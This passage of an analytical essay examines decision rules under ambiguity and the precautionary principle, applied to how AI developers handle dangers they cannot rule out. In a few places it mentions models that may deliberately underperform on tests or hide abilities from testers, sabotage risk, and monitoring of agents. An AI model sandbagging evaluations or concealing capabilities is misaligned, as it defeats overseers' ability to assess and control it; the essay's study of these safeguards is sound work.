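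### Formal rules for choosing between K and U

If the testers report only a range for U, the company needs a rule for comparing it with K's 2%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, analyse a worst-case rule. The decision-maker starts with a set C of probability distributions that they consider possible. For each option f, they calculate the expected utility under every distribution P in the set, where u measures how good each outcome is, and keep the lowest:

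value of f = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected value of u(f) under P

They then choose the option with the highest of these minimum values. K's worst case is 2% and U's is 3%, so the company chooses K. The rule also reproduces Ellsberg's pattern, because in the worst case bet I is worth $33.33 and bet II nothing, while bet III is worth $33.33 and bet IV $66.67.

Gilboa and Schmeidler show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if using this rule. The most distinctive axiom concerns hedging. If you like two options equally, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either one. A bet on either red or black from the urn with unknown proportions is worth nothing in the worst case. But if you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains.

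Critics can also use that coin toss to argue against paying extra for the known urn. If you can choose your colour, tossing a coin to choose it makes the unknown urn a fair bet too. This is a good reply to the two-urn preference, but it doesn't apply to U, because the company has no opposite bet to mix with it. No version of U does well exactly when the real one does badly.

A bigger problem is that the rule compares options only by their worst cases, which, as Ellsberg points out, ignores any evidence of how likely those cases are. A company that follows it would choose a system with a known failure rate of 2.9% over one whose rate lies between 0.01% and 3%, even if the testers thought the low end far more likely.

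A less extreme variant, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives some weight to the best case. If α is the weight on the worst case, then

value of U = α × 3% + (1 − α) × 0.5%

This equals K's 2% when α is 0.6. The company chooses K if it puts more weight than that on the worst case, and U if it puts less.

Ellsberg proposes a related rule that mixes the worst case with the best estimate. It uses ρ for how confident the decision-maker is in that estimate:

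value of U = ρ × 1.75% + (1 − ρ) × 3%

The company is indifferent between K and U when ρ is 0.8. This rule is a simple way to use separate reporting, because it keeps the score and the confidence rating apart until the company has to choose. But the rating has to be a number, so if the testers report "medium" confidence, someone must decide whether that means 0.7, which favours K, or 0.9, which favours U.

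Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use every possible probability and weight each one by how plausible it is. Their formula is

value of f = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

For each possible distribution π, the decision-maker calculates the expected utility of f and transforms it with a function φ. They then average the transformed values, weighted by their beliefs μ about which π is correct. If φ is a straight line, this is equivalent to ordinary expected utility. If φ is curved so that low expected utilities count disproportionately, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity.

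The company can apply the formula to U's possible failure rates, using squaring as φ. Suppose the testers think U's rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%. The average of the squares is (0.25 + 9) / 2 = 4.625, and its square root is about 2.15. The company should therefore treat U like a system with a known failure rate of 2.15%, and choose K.

Squaring the failure rate here represents a dislike of not knowing the rate. Every failure does the same harm, whereas the squared harm in the comparison of agents C and D means that clusters of failures do extra damage.

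Replacing the square with a higher power makes the company more cautious. It treats U as a 2.80% system with a power of 10 and as a 2.98% system with a power of 100. Klibanoff and colleagues describe the worst-case rule as the limit of their model when ambiguity aversion becomes infinite.

| Rule | U is treated like a known rate of | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 1.75% | U |
| Weighted, 0.5 on the worst case | 1.75% | U |
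| Weighted, 0.7 on the worst case | 2.25% | K |
| Squaring, belief split between the two ends | 2.15% | K |
| Squaring, belief spread evenly over the range | 1.89% | U |
| Worst case | 3% | K |

In the two squaring rows, the attitude to ignorance and the range of rates are the same. Only the testers' beliefs about the rates within that range differ, and this changes the decision. The worst-case rule can't reflect this difference.

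In an earlier version of the paper, Klibanoff and colleagues describe a manager who hears different probabilities from different experts and has a view about how credible each expert is. The manager may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, and want to act more cautiously on that guess than on a 20% chance in a lottery. The smooth model allows this, but the experts' evidence doesn't determine how much more cautious the manager should be.

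The model also works best when someone could eventually find out which probability was correct. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a new foundation in a person's preferences among options, and study the case where the person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. U fits this case if its failure rate is stable, since enough runs would reveal that rate, but a one-off catastrophe fits much less well.

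### Higher stakes and more confidence

Ellsberg's cautious person would trust a weak estimate when betting pennies. The economist Brian Hill based a decision rule on a similar idea in *Confidence and Decision* (2013). In his model, the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before a person may rely on it.

Suppose U's testers can give three ranges. They have low confidence in the narrowest one and high confidence in the widest:

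| Confidence | U's failure rate | Worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6% to 1.9% | 1.9% | U |
| Medium | 1.2% to 2.4% | 2.4% | K |
| High | 0.5% to 3% | 3% | K |

If the company is sorting newsletters, low confidence in the range may be enough, and it chooses U. If it is approving large payments, it needs more confidence and so a wider range. U's worst case in that range is worse than K's, so the company chooses K. Comparing ordinary expected harm can't produce this switch, because making every failure 1,000 times as harmful multiplies the expected harm from both systems by 1,000, and U stays ahead.

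Hill's rule gives a confidence rating a definite use and avoids always planning for the widest range, which is too timid. But the rule's result depends on how the company divides up its decisions. Releasing U to 1,000 small customers one at a time might count as 1,000 low-stakes decisions, while releasing it to all of them at once is one high-stakes decision, even though the total harm could be the same. A company could get the answer it wanted by splitting up the release, so somebody has to specify in advance what counts as one decision.

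In *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill apply this idea to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel gives many findings both a likelihood and a confidence rating, but readers still have to work out how to use the two together.

The panel's 2013 report, for example, estimates how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel has high confidence that warming is "likely" to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, meaning a probability of at least 66%, but only medium confidence that warming above 6°C is "very unlikely", meaning at most 10%. Under Hill's rule, a planner with moderate stakes can use both findings and assume at most a 10% chance of more than 6°C. A planner with very high stakes might accept only the high-confidence finding. That finding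 allows up to a 34% chance of warming outside the likely range without limiting how much of that chance is for warming above 6°C, so the planner may have to prepare for a probability well over 10%.

The confidence rating affects which findings planners can rely on, so the panel can make them cautious without raising any probability. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill therefore see value in giving ranges for the same quantity at more than one level of confidence. In most assessments, readers have to work with whichever level the assessors chose.

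### Refusing free information

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009) that people who accept Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept much stranger behaviour, such as refusing free information. This can happen when people bet on Ellsberg's three-colour urn.

Someone who uses the worst-case rule prefers bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow). Suppose that after the draw, but before they choose, a referee offers to tell them whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win, so the choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, the ball is red with a probability between 1/3 and 1, depending on how many of the 60 balls are black, and black with a probability between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the person now prefers III.

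Before hearing the answer, they prefer IV, but they know that afterwards they will never strictly prefer IV and will sometimes strictly prefer III. For now, IV is worth $66.67 to them in the worst case and III is worth $33.33, so if they expect to switch to III, they would pay up to $33.33 to stop the referee from telling them the answer. A company that used the rule this way might turn down a free test of an AI system because it feared what it would decide after seeing the result.

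Marciano Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that a person can plan for their own change of mind. On this view, the person in the example avoids the referee as a crude way to commit themselves to IV, not because they object to information as such. If they could place the bet on IV first, hearing the answer would do no harm. This makes their behaviour coherent, but their view of the same bet still changes once they hear the answer, and someone who can't commit will still pay to remain ignorant. The reply is more useful for a company than for a person at an urn, because a company can write down its release rule before it runs the tests.

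In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider remove the inconsistency by restricting which sets of probabilities a person may use. The set must be "rectangular", meaning it includes every combination of a possible probability for what the person learns first and a possible probability for what follows. Decisions made with such a set stay consistent as information arrives.

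The urn shows how this can go wrong. The probability of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and if the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red can be anything from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must therefore include the combination of no yellow and certain red, which means every ball is red, although the person knows that only 30 of the 90 are. Including this combination lowers IV's worst case to $0, while III's stays at $33.33. The person now prefers III both before and after the news, but they achieve this consistency only by considering an urn they know is impossible and giving up one of Ellsberg's choices.

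The solution also requires knowing in advance what information will arrive and in what order. If the referee instead offered to say whether the ball was red, the person would need a different set. Epstein and Schneider's method therefore suits a fixed schedule of tests better than an open-ended investigation of a new AI system.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people who make Ellsberg's choices may be misapplying a sensible habit of distrusting bets on unknown odds, since in everyday life the person offering such a bet often knows more than they do. If U's developer has seen its internal test results and won't publish them, the buyer has a good reason to think U is worse than its range suggests. But the refusal is evidence about U, so the buyer should account for it in the estimate of U's failure rate, which doesn't require a special dislike of ignorance.

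Ambiguity aversion has drawbacks, including more expected failures if the best estimate is good and sometimes a reason to avoid learning, but these don't prove that choosing K is irrational. A company with a long record of accurate estimates has little reason to accept these drawbacks. The case for K is stronger when the stakes are high and 1.75% can be defended only as the middle of a range.

### What this means for a risk score

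In all these models, ignorance affects the choice without changing what the evidence shows about U. Klibanoff and colleagues make this separation explicit, with beliefs μ describing what the decision-maker knows and a function φ describing their attitude to not knowing. An assessor can estimate μ from tests, but φ is a preference, so no test of U could show which φ is right.

If the assessor reports a single score of 2.15% for U, the score combines the expected failure rate with a margin for uncertainty. A reader can't tell whether the testers expect 21.5 failures in 1,000 jobs or expect 17.5 and dislike the uncertainty. An insurer who wants to predict the number of claims needs the 17.5. A regulator who is more cautious than the assessor might add a margin to the 2.15% without knowing that it already includes one.

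The adjustment also depends on what the person making it stands to gain or lose. The company loses money when U fails, so its worst case is a 3% failure rate. A security researcher who is paid for each failure they find earns less if U is reliable, so their worst case is 0.5%. Both use the same evidence, and neither figure is an estimate of how often U fails. Ellsberg says of his own rule that the weights it produces look like probabilities but change with the payoffs, and that the cautious person doesn't actually expect the worst.

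Worst-case scores can't be added up either. Suppose testers know that a system fails in 3% of jobs and that each failure either deletes a file or leaks one, but they don't know how often each happens. The worst case is 3% for deletions and 3% for leaks. A report that scored each danger at its worst case would imply a total failure rate of 6%, twice the known rate.

A cautious figure does less damage when the assessor also makes the decision and nobody else will use the score.

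Reporting a range doesn't completely separate belief from preference. Klibanoff and colleagues object to the worst-case model because its set of probabilities can mix the two. A wider set may mean that someone knows less or is more cautious. The same is true of U's range. A testing team that stops at 3% has decided that 4% isn't worth including, and a more cautious team with the same results might have included it. The testers can make this choice easier to see, and the range much more useful, by saying how sure they are that it contains the true rate, as in "90% sure that it is between 0.5% and 3%."

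## If a danger cannot be ruled out, should it be treated as real?

Regulators have to decide which unproven dangers to take seriously, such as the possibility that a new pesticide might cause cancer. Many rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that people may act against a serious danger before they have proof of it.

In 1992, governments put a weak version of the precautionary principle into the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development. Under the declaration, if there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures. A government can still reject a measure because it costs too much or because the danger is far-fetched.

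A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, comes close. It calls for precautions even when scientists haven't fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's supporters.

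Both versions are decision rules, and neither one asks an assessor to report a higher probability of harm.

Read literally, the strong version would stop a company from ever releasing an AI agent, because clean test runs never rule out failure. An agent that fails in 0.03% of runs, for example, still has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure. Anyone who uses the strong version therefore has to decide how unlikely a danger must be before they can ignore it.

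### When caution is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including caution. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a country that bans genetically modified crops may have less food. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who come to rely on the system may miss cases they would once have caught, but without it, patients may die of sepsis it would have detected. The hospital can't rule out either harm, so the strong version forbids both using the system and going without it.

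Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. People can picture the harm a new technology might do more easily than the harm from going without it. He largely accepts the weak version of the principle, which he considers sensible but close to a truism.

The philosopher Martin Peterson objects more formally in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He examines a rule that requires choosing the option less likely to end in a fatal outcome when the fatal outcomes are equally bad, which doesn't take numerical probabilities. Peterson proves that nobody can follow this rule and also satisfy several modest-looking requirements of rational choice. One of them is, roughly, that a small enough increase in the chance of disaster can be worth accepting for a better chance of a good result.

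For example, suppose one medical AI system has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. Another has a two in a billion chance, but would save 100,000 more lives a year. Peterson's rule requires choosing the first system, even if the second saved ten million lives. In a 2017 reply, the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem argued that the proof fails, partly because the rule doesn't capture what defenders of precaution mean. That seems right, since few of them would choose the first system here. But they still have to say how much extra danger a benefit can justify.

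In *Should the Precautionary Principle Guide Our Actions or Our Beliefs?* (2007), Peterson suggests that precaution should still guide beliefs. People might, for instance, prefer mistakenly believing that something is dangerous to mistakenly believing that it is safe. Ignorance would then affect the finding instead of the decision rule. But Sunstein's objection applies here too. If the hospital leans towards "dangerous" whenever it is unsure, it must also do so when judging the option of working without the system, and its beliefs no longer help it choose.

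### Two narrower versions

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits the principle to cases where planning for the worst makes sense. Gardiner, also a philosopher, takes three conditions for this from John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what caution guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they find unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the bad outcomes must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined dangers.

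The hospital fails the second condition, because it cares a great deal about the lives that the system might save. It may fail the third as well, since doing without the system could also end badly. So Gardiner's version avoids Sunstein's objection, but only because it doesn't apply to the hospital. It applies better to a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, because almost nobody loses anything they value. Gardiner leaves open how to tell a realistic danger from an imagined one, which is often what people disagree about when a technology has no history of catastrophes.

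In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel tries to cover more cases. Steel says a usable version of the principle specifies how much evidence of a danger is enough, how bad the harm must be and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportional to the threat, and proportionality requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet this requirement.

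The consistency requirement addresses Sunstein's objection directly. If "might cause deaths" is enough to forbid the sepsis system, it is also enough to forbid doing without it. A rule that forbids both is inconsistent, so the hospital needs a more selective one. The hospital could require some evidence of a mechanism, such as a trial in which doctors who relied on the system became less attentive.

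A rough calculation shows why the cost of the precaution matters so much, although Steel wants a principle that works even when nobody can supply the numbers. Suppose a company can't rule out that its model could help people build weapons. If the model can, the expected harm is $10 billion. A filter would prevent 90% of that harm and cost $50 million. Compared with doing nothing, the filter is worth its cost if the probability that the model has this ability is above

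$50 million / $9 billion = about 0.6%

Withholding the model would prevent all the harm but would cost, say, $5 billion in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50%. Assessors who put the probability anywhere from 2% to 30% can agree to use the filter and release the model without settling on a figure.

The consistency test doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. When every option, including caution, could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, a rule of avoiding plausible catastrophes recommends against all of them. The company then has to require more evidence until the rule favours one option, at which point it is comparing probabilities again.

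### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing how dangerous it was. The company's policy required stronger safeguards for models that reached certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections instead of the baseline ASL-2.

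Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections to be adequate, but had improved at some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided in advance to give its next top model the stronger protections, even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them working before it needed them, and expected to need to improve them with practice.

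Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, including some on acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. None of this showed that Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a weapon. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, but was applying it as a precaution because it could not rule this out. It was still evaluating the model and might go back to ASL-2 if the baseline protections turned out to be enough.

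Anthropic applied "cannot rule out" selectively, though a looser use would have covered every new model. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, didn't approach the threshold, and it ruled out the need for the still stricter ASL-4 on Opus 4.

The precaution also imposed a fairly small burden. Anthropic used classifiers, AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate questions and add a moderate amount of computing. Vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also protected the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it without safeguards, by limiting how fast data could leave its systems and requiring two people to authorise access. A biologist whose legitimate question was blocked had a real complaint, but nobody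 could plausibly say that the filter might cause a catastrophe. The decision therefore passes Steel's consistency test easily and comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions.

When Anthropic announced the release, it described the rule behind its decision in two ways. It said that its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. It also said that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. Like Wingspread, the first description puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe enough for the baseline, while the second lets the company decide whether to be cautious. Both led to the same safeguards for Opus 4, but the difference would matter more if the safeguards were expensive.

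If Anthropic had resolved its doubts by declaring the threshold crossed, the safeguards would have been the same. But governments and rival companies would have read that Opus 4 could significantly help people build such weapons, which the tests hadn't established. If later evidence had shown that it couldn't, Anthropic would have had to retract a finding rather than just remove a precaution.

### A threshold that became harder to rule out

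By February 2026, Anthropic had a similar problem with a different threshold, AI R&D-4, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, the policy required the company to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

This time, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, as its policy's update page records (Anthropic, 2026). But it added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It kept that promise by publishing a report on Opus 4.6.

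So a negative finding came with much of the documentation that a positive one would have required. This is sensible, because an analysis of sabotage is useful whether or not the model can replace a junior researcher. But it depends on a line that Anthropic drew for itself. Under the stricter reading of Anthropic's rule for Opus 4, a company that finds a threshold hard to rule out should start to doubt that its model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was still on the safe side of the line, and outsiders had to trust that judgement, which Anthropic described as subjective.

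### What version 3 of the policy changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme. Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, and used biology as the example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported also gave ambiguous results, and studies of this kind took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

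When Anthropic could not rule out a danger, it applied the safeguards anyway. It found that this worked inside the company but failed to persuade anyone else. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and other developers to act, but "we can't rule it out" made a weak case. This is a real disadvantage of leaving the finding open. Reporting a higher risk would have been more persuasive, but Anthropic would have been claiming more than it knew.

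According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the earlier versions also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments.

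Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends, for each threshold it lists, that any frontier developer "make a strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. This keeps the burden of proof on developers to show safety. An inconclusive test isn't a strong argument, so ignorance counts against them. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For the weapons threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For other dangers, it mostly promises research, monitoring and regular public reports on risk.

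One of the new thresholds builds ignorance into its definition. It covers widely used AI systems with access to sensitive assets if it is "plausible", even if unproven, that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. While the danger is merely plausible, a fairly simple argument based on the model's limited abilities may be enough. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer should add evidence from monitoring, internal restrictions and tests of the model's behaviour. This is proportionality in Steel's sense. The threshold also avoids the trouble with Opus 4.6, because a company no longer has to decide whether a model can replace a junior researcher before it starts to analyse sabotage.

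The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to define. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it contributes to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reworded the second test in April and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A rule for dangers that can't be ruled out depends on a clear description of the danger, and this description has kept changing.

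Anthropic's reason for the new structure resembles Sunstein's objection, because it holds that caution has a danger of its own that can't be ruled out. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. This is a precautionary argument for dropping the promise to pause, and Steel's consistency condition gives a fair way to test it. If a plausible story about catastrophe isn't enough to justify a pause, then one about rivals isn't enough to justify dropping the promise. Both need evidence, and Anthropic could point to the slow progress of government action on AI safety. That is some evidence that others wouldn't stop, but it does little to show how much more dangerous the world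 would be if Anthropic did.

The policy still promises delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to build one, it will hold back until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have good safety measures. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Ignorance about competitors can therefore leave it with no commitment to delay, whereas under the old policy ignorance about a model could trigger the safeguards. Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

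### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's case moved faster and ended with a finding. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach. The framework has two thresholds for each dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

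An internal safety group reviews the test results and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, work on safeguards begins before any formal finding. The framework also treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but doesn't say how much it adjusts them.

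In places, OpenAI also lets ignorance change the finding. If a model may be deliberately underperforming on tests, the framework suggests either finding a test method that overcomes this or using a conservative upper bound for the model's ability. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Only readers of the accompanying text would learn that the High label was a precaution. By December, the company was planning as though any new model could pose a "high" risk, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief.

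On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It based this conclusion on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI immediately isolated the environments where it tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its work as an agent. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the stricter requirements.

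These steps went well beyond those for Opus 4 and were more burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. OpenAI had yet to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold. These measures were only partly due to the doubt about Astra. OpenAI was also responding to a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which did not involve Astra.

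Even so, "cannot rule out" led to weaker restrictions than a Critical finding would have. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In August, OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements. The distinction between a possible and an established danger therefore made a practical difference, as it had not for Opus 4.

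Twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had changed the finding, and that the company now believed the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

The precaution turned out to be justified, and OpenAI had stricter controls in place several weeks earlier than if it had waited for proof. Anthropic was still in its zone of ambiguity about biology nine months after releasing Opus 4. One likely reason is that testers can quickly check whether a model has broken into a computer, but nobody can safely check whether it has helped a novice build a biological weapon. A precaution meant to last "until we know more" may therefore become permanent in fields where testing is unsafe,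 even if it is brief in others.

OpenAI has since moved towards asking for a safety argument before the danger appears. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an aspiration. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. Rules like these apply even without a worrying test result, so they also cover models that testers have barely examined.

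### Safety margins without a number

Another way to allow for ignorance is to leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. The buffer was meant to let tests give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level.

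Anthropic dropped the figure of six in October 2024. It admitted that the tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and explained that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. That is a fair reason to distrust the figure, but a developer that doesn't know how large a buffer it needs has some reason to choose a larger one. After the change, nobody outside the company could check whether there was a buffer.

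Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes a margin but doesn't state its size. The company defines critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one to flag a model that may reach the level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind found that the model hadn't reached the critical level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. As with Opus 4, the finding didn't change, although the first response was mainly preparation.

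Doubt has less effect under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025). In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote passages from February 2025 in which Meta ties its measures to thresholds and to "any significant risks that we identify". Under that wording, an inconclusive test doesn't trigger any measures by itself.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires signatories to set criteria for an acceptable risk and apply them with a safety margin. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The Code's chapter on safety and security recognises the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. The safety margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk"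 and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. A model may become more capable after its assessment, testers may fail to draw out everything it can do, and someone may get around the safeguards.

This is a good list of what can go wrong, but "appropriate" gives a developer a lot of freedom. Suppose a company treats a score of 60% on a test of hacking skill as the limit of acceptable risk, and its model scores 52%. The risk is acceptable with a 5-point margin but not with a 10-point one. The company has to justify its criteria, so a regulator could ask how far earlier tests underestimated earlier models. If repeated testing of those models later raised their scores by 9 points on average, a 5-point margin would be hard to defend. Toxicologists have long used fixed factors to set such margins, but the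 Code leaves each company to work out its own.

| Framework | What ignorance changes | Size of the safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | The margin | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The safeguards | "Sufficiently far" below the threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | How strong an argument for safety a developer should make, mostly as a recommendation | Not stated |
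| OpenAI | The safeguards, and sometimes the finding | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The margin, through alert thresholds | Not stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Nothing specific in the quoted passages | Not stated |
| EU Code | The margin | "Appropriate" |

If a company does not state its margin, readers will also find it hard to tell whether it has counted the same ignorance twice, once in the model's score and again in the margin.

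### Do these frameworks assume too much knowledge?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer think the problem is more fundamental than missing numbers. Their essay appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and covers frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. The frameworks are meant to help developers avoid the mines they can detect, and a few are also meant to improve detection, but they contain hardly anything about mines that nobody can detect yet.

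Collman and colleagues show the problem by inserting missing words into the companies' own sentences. They add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its baseline standard was appropriate for all its current models, and "we assess to" to Google DeepMind's reference to models that pose risks of severe harm. The added words distinguish what a model can do from what testers found. This distinction matters most for a model that can hide its abilities, because it may score below every threshold, and then nobody would ask whether the danger can be ruled out.

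Their best example is persuasion. In its March 2025 framework, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the ability well enough. This comes close to what the Rio Declaration tells governments not to do. A few months later, the company treated ignorance about biological weapons as a reason for stronger safeguards. The difference was that its commitments already covered biological weapons, and "cannot rule out" rules protect against a danger only after someone has defined a threshold for it.

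Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including the chance that they have failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous ability. They think a company should put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and stop if the risk exceeds the benefits.

Anthropic's explanation of version 3 is a partial reply, although the company didn't write it as one. Anthropic concedes that its tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and says it applied safeguards in those cases without waiting for an answer. A developer that does this isn't treating a test result as the truth. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which came out too late for the essay to cover, also says that tests give only a lower bound on ability. So the charge that developers confuse measured with actual ability is weaker than it was. The charge about unlisted dangers still stands, because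 applying safeguards in doubtful cases does nothing about a danger that nobody is testing for.

The demand for numbers is harder to judge. Nobody has a good method for estimating dangers that no one has thought of, and a company under commercial pressure would probably guess low. But a published guess would at least show outsiders what a release depends on, for example that one company needs the chance of catastrophe to be below 1% to justify its work while another needs it to be below 0.01%. Part of the disagreement is about the probability itself, not about how to act under ignorance. Collman and colleagues believe that, at the current level of understanding, disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds an AI far more capable than humans. Someone who accepts that doesn't need a precautionary principle, because the expected harm would already be reason enough to stop.

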